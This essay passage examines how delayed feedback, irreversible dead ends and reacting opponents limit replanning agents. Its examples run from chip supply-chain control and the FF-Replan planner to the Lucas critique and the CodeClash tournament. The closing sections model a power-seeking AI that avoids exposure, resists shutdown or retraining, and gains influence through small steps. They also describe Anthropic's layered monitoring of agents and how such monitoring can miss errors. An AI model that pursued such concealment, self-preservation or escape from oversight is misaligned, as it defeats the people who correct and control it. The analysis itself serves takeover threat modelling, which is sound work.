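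Anthropic found no sustained doubling in the pace of its research, according to its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a report on the model's abilities and risks. That is compatible with the 26%, because if the tasks Claude leads had taken 26% of everyone's time and now took none, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, so the gain could be larger, but people still need time to make decisions and computers still need time to train models. Anthropic also found that human code review had become a constraint once Claude was writing more of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

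Anthropic has used AI to speed up supervision too. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. Software checked every action, usually within seconds, before an agent carried it out. A slower system flagged about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further review and passed about 50 of the most urgent to people. This resembles layered control in a robot, with a fast automatic loop for errors the software recognizes and a slow human loop for a small selection of the rest. If the software misses some kind of error, people may not learn of it until the damage appears.

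### Planning around a wait that stays the same

Faster office work cannot remove the time it takes to manufacture chips. *A Model Predictive Control Strategy for Supply Chain Management in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Wang, Rivera and colleagues, 2004) simulates a supply chain in which a batch of chips spends 30 to 45 days in the first factory, and longer when the factory is busy. Assembly and testing take another five to seven days.

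A receding-horizon controller looked 70 days ahead and decided how much work each factory should start. Its score penalized both changes in the amount of work started and stocks that differed from their targets. Its simple model assumed fixed production times, but those in the simulated factories varied randomly.

Without the penalty for changes, the controller overreacted, repeatedly overloading the later factories and running out of finished chips. With the penalty, the variance of the work started at the first factory fell by 99%, and far fewer orders went unfilled. Wang and colleagues put the reductions in unfilled orders at 90.5% for fast chips and 73.6% for slow ones, but they give the same two percentages for the variance of the work inside two factories, so one pair may be a copying error.

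When the factories produced too few fast chips, no adjustment to the controller prevented large backlogs. Adding 20% to 30% more capacity cut the unfilled orders for fast chips by 93.7%, but someone outside the controller had to decide to build that capacity, based on longer-term forecasts. *Model predictive control strategies for supply chain management in semiconductor manufacturing* (Wang, Rivera and Kempf, 2007) therefore presents this kind of controller as one level in a hierarchy of decisions.

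The controller also depended on forecasts of demand. Rivera (2016), in *Production-Inventory Systems*, concludes that feedback alone generally controls such systems poorly. If production takes five days and demand suddenly rises from 100 to 150 units a day, stock falls by 250 units before the first extra units arrive. A correct forecast ten days ahead lets the factory start those units early enough to keep stock from falling. But if the forecast is 150 and demand rises only to 120, the factory makes 150 units too many before it can correct the mistake. A forecast can therefore compensate for the delay only as far as the future is predictable.

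These results come from simulations. Intel later used controllers of this kind in its supply chain, but the clearest measured gains there came from a different method, which calculates how much stock to keep at each point. *Optimizing Inventory Levels Within Intel's Channel Supply Demand Operations* reports that total stock fell by more than 11% in the first year. Products that used the method also had service levels eight percentage points higher than those of other products. The method put stock where customers would notice the wait least, but it didn't make production faster.

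### Fast decisions in firms and a government

Some organizations spend most of the feedback loop deciding what to do. In *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments*, Kathleen Eisenhardt (1989) compared eight microcomputer companies. The fastest made major strategic decisions in less than four months, while the slowest took more than a year. The fast companies used more information than the slow ones, especially current figures about their own operations, and compared several options at once.

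Suppose the other three stages of the loop take six months in total. A company that takes twelve months to decide has an 18-month loop, and one that takes three months has a nine-month loop. An AI that decided instantly would have a six-month loop. It would be three times as fast as the first company but only one and a half times as fast as the second. So an AI's advantage from quick decisions depends a lot on how quickly its competitors decide.

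Eisenhardt found that the fast companies also performed better. This is weak evidence that speed was the reason, because she studied only eight companies and good managers might decide quickly and also run their companies well in other ways. She studied how long managers took to decide, not how long the market took to respond.

Chile tried to shorten the observing stage for much of its nationalized industry through Project Cybersyn. Eden Medina's history *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011) describes the attempt. From 1971 to 1973, Salvador Allende's government worked with the British management theorist Stafford Beer to connect factories to Santiago by telex, a network for sending typed messages. Factories reported figures such as output, supplies of raw materials and absenteeism, and a computer program checked them for unusual changes. The factory would have the first chance to correct a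 problem, and the next level of management would be told if it didn't do so within a set time.

In October 1972, truck owners went on strike, and officials used Cybersyn's telex network to find supplies and direct the trucks that were still running. Allende's government survived the strike, but it also brought military officers into the cabinet, so it is hard to say how much the network contributed. The coup of September 1973 ended the project before the whole system was in regular use. Cybersyn is therefore good evidence that a government can get news from distant factories faster, but it is not a good measure of whether the factories ran better.

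### Substitutes for waiting

If an organization can't make the world respond sooner, it can try to learn the likely response another way. For example, it can run a pilot trial, testing a change on a small scale and keeping everything else the same for comparison. A pilot limits the damage from a mistake, but it doesn't make customers respond faster. In the pricing example, a company that runs a full 30-week pilot before changing all its prices needs 60 weeks to see the final result.

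Pilots also need enough cases to tell a real effect from chance. Suppose weekly sales at otherwise similar shops have a standard deviation of 10%, and a new layout raises sales by 2%. The company would need about 200 shops with the new layout and 200 with the old one before the difference was twice its standard error. An AI can choose a better layout to test and can sometimes adjust for known differences between shops, but it can't eliminate the random variation in too small a sample. A small trial will also miss effects that appear only at full scale, such as a shortage of a part that every shop now needs.

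A computer can simulate years of sales in an afternoon. Simulation works well when the important processes are familiar and somebody has measured them. The chip controller managed with a crude model partly because it received fresh stock figures before each plan. A company that simulates a ten-year strategy instead of observing its results has no new data to correct the model's errors. The problem is worst when the company tries something new, because there are no records of how customers responded to a product that nobody has sold.

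If renewals take 20 weeks, a company might get earlier but less reliable feedback from a leading indicator, such as how often customers use the product in the first month. It may then choose actions that improve the indicator without improving renewals. Suppose an AI compares 1,000 strategies using an indicator that equals each strategy's true value plus an error, and that the true values and errors vary independently and by the same amount. If the AI picks the strategy with the highest score, on average half of that strategy's apparent advantage is error.

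The search is still useful, since the chosen strategy's true value is about 2.3 standard deviations above average, against 1.1 for someone who compares ten strategies. But this assumes that no strategy raises its score by deceiving customers or altering the records. If a few do, a wider search is more likely to find one.

An organization can also choose work that brings results sooner. An AI trying to make money could sell software online instead of bidding for government contracts. Its speed would help more there because customers may respond the same day. But some goals don't have a quick version. A large online income, for example, is not the same as control of a government or an army.

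Delegation also avoids the wait, by letting staff correct local problems before news reaches the top. How well it works depends on what the staff know and whether they cooperate. In Intel's pilot of its stock method, workers overrode the algorithm's figures about half the time, according to Supply Chain Dive. Some may have distrusted the algorithm, but others probably knew things it didn't account for, since the researchers improved its fit before using it more widely. A manager who banned all overrides would have lost that information.

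Staff can also delay feedback by withholding information. If a factory manager hides a shortfall until the end of the quarter, headquarters may learn of it 13 weeks late, even if the factory sends figures every minute. An AI could compare the manager's reports with deliveries and electricity use, but staff who know about the checks may find ways around them. Patel's automated firms, staffed by copies of an AI, would avoid some of this concealment but would still rely on suppliers, officials and customers, who may have their own reasons to delay or mislead them. Even if everyone reported honestly, production would still take time, as brewing does in the Beer Game.

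## Irreversible moves and opponents who react

An agent that replans can correct an error only if some plan still leads from its new situation to the goal. A driver who finds a bridge closed can take another road, but one who has driven off the bridge is in a dead end, where no plan leads to the destination. Late feedback usually makes an agent slower or less accurate, but feedback that arrives after a dead end can't help it reach the goal.

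### A planner that counts on luck

*FF-Replan* (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007) describes a program that relied almost entirely on replanning. The program planned as if the outcomes of uncertain actions were certain. The original version kept only the most likely outcome of each action. If a robot's gripper dropped a block 25% of the time, the program planned as if the gripper never dropped anything. A later version treated every possible outcome as a separate action and let the planner pick the most convenient, as if it could control which one occurred. Both versions followed the plan until something unexpected happened, then planned again from there.

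The original version of FF-Replan won the first international competition for planning under uncertainty, in 2004, where each planner had 15 minutes to attempt a problem 30 times. The win surprised its designers, who describe the program as a strawman. Younes, Littman and colleagues point out in *The First Probabilistic Track of the International Planning Competition* (2005) that 14 of the 20 problems involved stacking blocks or delivering boxes. A planner could always recover from a dropped block or a lost truck in these problems. FF-Replan did worse than most of its rivals on the other six.

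The organizers had designed some of those six to defeat replanners. In Tireworld, a car has a 15% chance of a flat tyre on each move, and a flat without a spare is a dead end. The shortest route takes nine moves, so a car that doesn't collect spares has a 23% chance (0.85⁹) of getting through. A longer route past several spares works about 57% of the time. Towers of Hanoise is a version of the Towers of Hanoi puzzle in which a disk may fall and disappear for good. Clearing the four smaller disks takes three moves if they are moved two at a time, with a 51% chance of success, or fifteen moves if they are moved one at a time, with an 86% chance.

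Yoon and colleagues later ran the newer version of FF-Replan on the same problems:

| Problem | Best possible success rate | FF-Replan, newer version | Best rival that planned over probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tireworld | 57% | 23% | 53% |
| Towers of Hanoise | 62% | 37% | 57% |
| Exploding Blocksworld | 49% | 17% | 0% |

The table leaves out one rival whose good results in Tireworld came from a fault in the competition's server. On the first two problems, FF-Replan's scores matched those Younes and colleagues had calculated for a planner that only minimizes the number of moves.

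In Exploding Blocksworld, where a block may destroy whatever it lands on, FF-Replan did badly, but the planners that considered the explosions never succeeded. FF-Replan also outscored every entrant in the 2006 competition on five of the nine kinds of problem, including three with dead ends. Yoon and colleagues think this was mainly because the other methods could not cope with such large problems, though they also found that some of the dead ends mattered less than they had expected. A fast planner that ignores a danger can therefore beat one that considers it but can't finish its calculations.

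### When ignoring unlikely outcomes fails

Little and Thiébaux (2007), in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, worked out which problems need a planner that accounts for probabilities. *Probabilistically interesting planning problems* (2018), a blog post about their analysis, lists three conditions for such problems. There must be more than one path to the goal, and the agent's choices must affect which path it follows. At some point on the way, one action must also be more likely than another to lead to a dead end, although the agent could still reach the goal after either.

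A test problem by Thiébaux and Little meets all three conditions. A person is on a roof and the ladder has fallen. If the person calls for help, someone will certainly put it back. Climbing down without it takes one fewer step but has a 40% chance of a fatal fall. A planner that keeps only the most likely outcome chooses to climb down.

The same thing happens on longer routes. Suppose an agent can reach its goal in three steps, each with a 20% chance of a dead end, or in ten safe steps. The short route succeeds 51% of the time (0.8³). A replanner that ignores unlikely outcomes plans as if all three steps will work, so it takes the short route. If a step fails, replanning can't help because the agent can no longer reach the goal.

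The short route would be the better choice if failures weren't final. If each failure only meant returning to the start, the agent would always arrive eventually, after 4.8 steps on average. If one failure in ten were a dead end and the rest only used up a turn, the agent would arrive 93% of the time. The replanner chooses the short route in all these cases because its simplified model leaves out what happens after a failure.

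### Remedies that need foresight

The most direct remedy is to plan with probabilities, considering all the outcomes of each action and choosing the plan with the best overall prospects. The agent then needs to know how likely each outcome is, including disasters it has never experienced.

A planner needs to decide how bad a dead end is. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) notes that a standard model of planning under uncertainty assumes the goal can always be reached, so it can't describe an aircraft that might crash in a storm. If every route might end in a dead end, every route has an infinite average cost, so an agent that minimizes the average cost of reaching its goal has no reason to prefer a 1% risk to a 50% risk.

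One solution is to give the dead end a finite penalty. If each step has a penalty of 1, the short route in the example has an average penalty of 2.44 plus 0.488 times the dead-end penalty. It is better than the ten-step route if the dead-end penalty is below about 15.5. An agent that loses little in a dead end will therefore take risks that another agent would avoid.

A contingency plan specifies in advance what to do after each outcome. With two possible outcomes at each of 20 steps, a complete plan has about a million branches. Mausam, Smith and Thiébaux, in *Probabilistic Temporal Planning*, list dead ends, safety and lost opportunities among the problems with replanning, but they call this kind of plan "very difficult". Planning for a few important branches is easier and can help even when there are no dead ends. In an example from *POrTAL* (2025), a robot looking for a cup should check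 the kitchen table on its way to the desk. FF-Replan would generally go straight to the desk and come back if the cup wasn't there.

An agent can also keep its options open, for example by carrying a spare tyre or holding cash in reserve. This takes less detailed foresight, but the agent still has to know what kind of trouble to expect, since a spare tyre doesn't help if the car runs out of fuel.

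Keeping options open becomes harder when time is short. In *Online Planning in MDPs with Stochastic Durative Actions*, Berman, Brafman and Karpas compare a risky action that leads to a dead end if it fails with a safe one that the agent can retry. Suppose the agent has five turns, each action takes one turn, and the risky action works 70% of the time and the safe one 20%. Using only the safe action gives the agent a 67% chance of success, slightly less than a single risky attempt. The best approach is to try the safe action for four turns and, if it hasn't worked, the risky one on the last turn, which raises the chance to 88%. But a replanner can do this only if it takes the deadline into account from the start.

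Delayed feedback reduces the number of attempts an agent can make before its deadline. An agent with 15 months can try the safe action 15 times if it learns each result within a month, and it then succeeds 96% of the time. If each result takes three months, it gets only five tries.

All these remedies require some of the foresight that engineers hoped to avoid by replanning, because the agent has to recognize a dead end before it gets there. Language-model agents can be poor at this. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) varied only the planning method of agents that answered questions by following links through a network of facts. Agents that judged one step at a time often took links that looked best at first but led to worse parts of the network, and they rarely recovered. Considering more paths at once only delayed the mistake, while looking further ahead helped.

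Another approach is to make the agent's mistakes reversible. *Travel Back To Move Forward* (2026) points out that when a language-model agent changes its mind, the effects of its earlier actions remain in its environment. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, save copies of the agent's context and environment so that it can return to an earlier state and try again. This could restore a deleted file, but it works only for things the software controls, which don't include, for example, a customer's trust.

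### An AI with something to lose

Replanning doesn't answer the version of the brittleness critique in which one failure can end the whole attempt. An AI seeking power could face this problem, because the people in charge might shut it down or retrain it if it were exposed. If each of 20 moves has a 3% chance of exposing the AI, it gets through all of them only 54% of the time. It also can't learn the risks by trial and error if the first failure ends the attempt. When feedback is slow, the AI may make several more moves before it learns that an early one aroused suspicion.

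A deadline could push the AI towards riskier moves. If it expects a newer model to replace it within a year, it may prefer a poor chance of success now to no chance later. Such attempts would often fail, and the failures would warn people about later attempts. An AI that loses little by failing would have a similar reason to take risks.

The opposing argument is that an AI could gain a lot of power without making any risky moves, since many small steps towards power would look sensible to a human board. If one of these steps goes badly, the AI loses a little and tries something else, much like FF-Replan after it drops a block, so it needs little foresight.

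However, if the AI can reverse a step, people often can too. A company that lets an AI run its purchasing department can take the department back. The AI may therefore gain a lot of influence through small steps but be unable to keep it once people object.

But a series of reversible steps can add up to something very hard to reverse. A company might be able to take back any one of ten departments within a month, but have too few experienced staff left to take back all ten at once. It would then be at a dead end, which it could have foreseen and avoided by keeping enough people who knew the work.

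The argument from small steps is more convincing than the argument from dead ends about how an AI might gain influence, but less convincing about any later attempt to take control from people who resist. There is little direct evidence for either argument because both rest on analogies with much simpler problems.

### Opponents who learn the policy

Unlike a flat tyre, an opponent observes the agent and changes its own plans in response. This can make even accurate feedback hard to interpret. Suppose a company improves its product enough to raise sales by 10%, and in the same quarter a rival's discount cuts them by 15%. The company sees sales fall by 6.5% and may abandon a good change. *Evolving in the Agent Jungle via History-Informed Opponent Awareness* (2026) describes this problem in groups of adapting language-model agents. A change may also look better than it is because it exploits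 a temporary weakness in the current opponents. Researchers can test an agent against earlier opponents in a simulation, but a company can't run the same test against its past competitors.

Opponents may also mislead a planner deliberately. People who suspect an AI might hide their suspicion while they gather evidence, so the AI sees nothing unusual. In *When Agents Lie* (2026), language models play games in which they plan privately, announce what they will do and then make their real choice. Each model receives its own notes on which of the others kept their word in earlier rounds. These notes help against frequent liars but not against an opponent who stays honest until the one occasion that matters.

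People may also change their behaviour once they understand what the agent is doing. The economist Robert Lucas made this point, now called the Lucas critique, in 1976 about models that governments used to choose economic policies. The models relied on patterns in past behaviour, but that behaviour depended partly on what people expected the government to do. A new policy would change those expectations, so the old patterns might disappear.

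For example, a shop sells 100 coats a week at $100 each. When it holds an occasional surprise sale, it sells 300 in a week at $60 each. The manager calculates that holding a sale every fourth week will raise revenue over four weeks from $40,000 to $48,000. Then customers learn the schedule. If half of those who would have bought at full price wait for the sale, revenue is only $42,000. If all of them wait, it is $36,000, less than the $40,000 the shop would make at full price every week. The manager's figures were accurate, but they came from customers who didn't know a sale was coming.

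Economists disagree about how much this matters in practice. According to *Seventy Years of Identifying the Phillips Curve and the Policy Rule* (2026), Rudebusch found in 2005 that the effect on models of monetary policy was modest, while Lindé had argued in 2001 that a common test could not detect it in small samples.

*Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) describes Leeper and Zha's argument that old patterns can remain useful if a policy change is so modest that the public is slow to notice it. This partly supports the argument from small steps, since modest moves by the agent would leave other people's behaviour more predictable. But many small moves in one direction eventually form a pattern that people can notice. If each month's figure differs from normal by half its usual standard deviation, the average difference is twice its standard error after 16 months.

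The brittleness critique is a serious problem for an AI that has learned how officials and companies behave from records, because those records mostly describe people who weren't trying to stop an AI from taking control. People have a similar problem predicting the AI, since its behaviour in ordinary work may not show what it would do if it had a chance to take power.

### A tournament between programmers

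*CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret et al., 2025) tested how well language models replan against opponents that also replan. Two models each wrote a program to play a game such as poker or a simulated tank battle. After every round, each model received the logs and had up to 30 turns to change its program. It could not see the other model's program, and its only memory of earlier rounds was what it had written in its own files. Eight models played 1,680 tournaments of 15 rounds across six games.

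The strongest model overall, Claude Sonnet 4.5, won 71% of its rounds. After losing a round, it won the next less than a third of the time. After five losses in a row, it won the next round less than 15% of the time, and the other models less than 10%. The researchers conclude that the models had trouble reconsidering a strategy that wasn't working.

These figures alone don't prove that, because a model that has just lost a round is more likely to be facing a strong opponent. A model that won every round against 60% of its opponents and 27.5% of rounds against the rest would also win 71% overall. It would win only 27.5% of the rounds that followed a loss, even if nobody ever changed a program.

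Other results give better evidence of poor adaptation. The models often invented reasons for a defeat, or changed their programs without checking whether the change helped. They also struggled against opponents that never adapted. Claude Sonnet 4.5 didn't win a single round against one program written by a human expert. In another test, models had to beat two series of increasingly strong human-written programs, with seven rounds against each program. None finished either series, although GPT-5 mini reached the 57th of 58 programs in one. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to lie in learning from feedback, even when opponents don't react.

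Seeing an opponent's plan also helped less than one might expect. In one version, three models could read the program their opponent had used in the previous round. GPT-5's win rate rose by 7.8 percentage points, although it looked at the opponent's program in only 12.8% of rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 looked in almost every round, and its win rate fell slightly.

The winner changed from one round to the next 18.2% of the time with two players and 48.4% of the time with six. This suggests that an AI facing several independent opponents might find it harder to stay ahead.

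The models date from 2025, and newer ones may adapt better. The experiment also gave them quick, accurate feedback and let them play the next round even after a bad loss, but an AI seeking power would have neither advantage.

### Who responds first

The AI's opponents also get feedback slowly. A regulator may need months to notice a problem and years to change a rule, so the AI's delay matters mainly relative to theirs.

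Suppose opponents need time R to notice and block the AI's current approach, and the AI then needs time A to find another that works. If the AI makes progress only while an approach is working, it makes progress for R / (R + A) of the time. This fraction depends only on the ratio of R to A. It is 92% if opponents need twelve months and the AI needs one, and 8% if the AI needs twelve months and its opponents need one.

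Dead ends make the absolute times matter as well. Suppose the AI has a 20% chance of permanent shutdown each time its opponents block it. If they take twelve months to block it and it takes one month to respond, they block it nine times in ten years, and it has a 13% chance of surviving all nine. If both sides take twice as long, the opponents block it only four times, and its chance of surviving rises to 41%. So an AI can respond much faster than its opponents and still be unlikely to survive.

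The same slow institutions may delay both sides. An AI that needs a permit has to wait for officials, and so do opponents who want those officials to stop it. The AI gains most where it can act by computer and its opponents have to go through committees, although, as Barak and Edelman argue, those opponents would have AI tools too.

Opponents can also act before they finish a slow process. A legislature may need two years to pass a law, but the company running the AI could suspend it the same afternoon.
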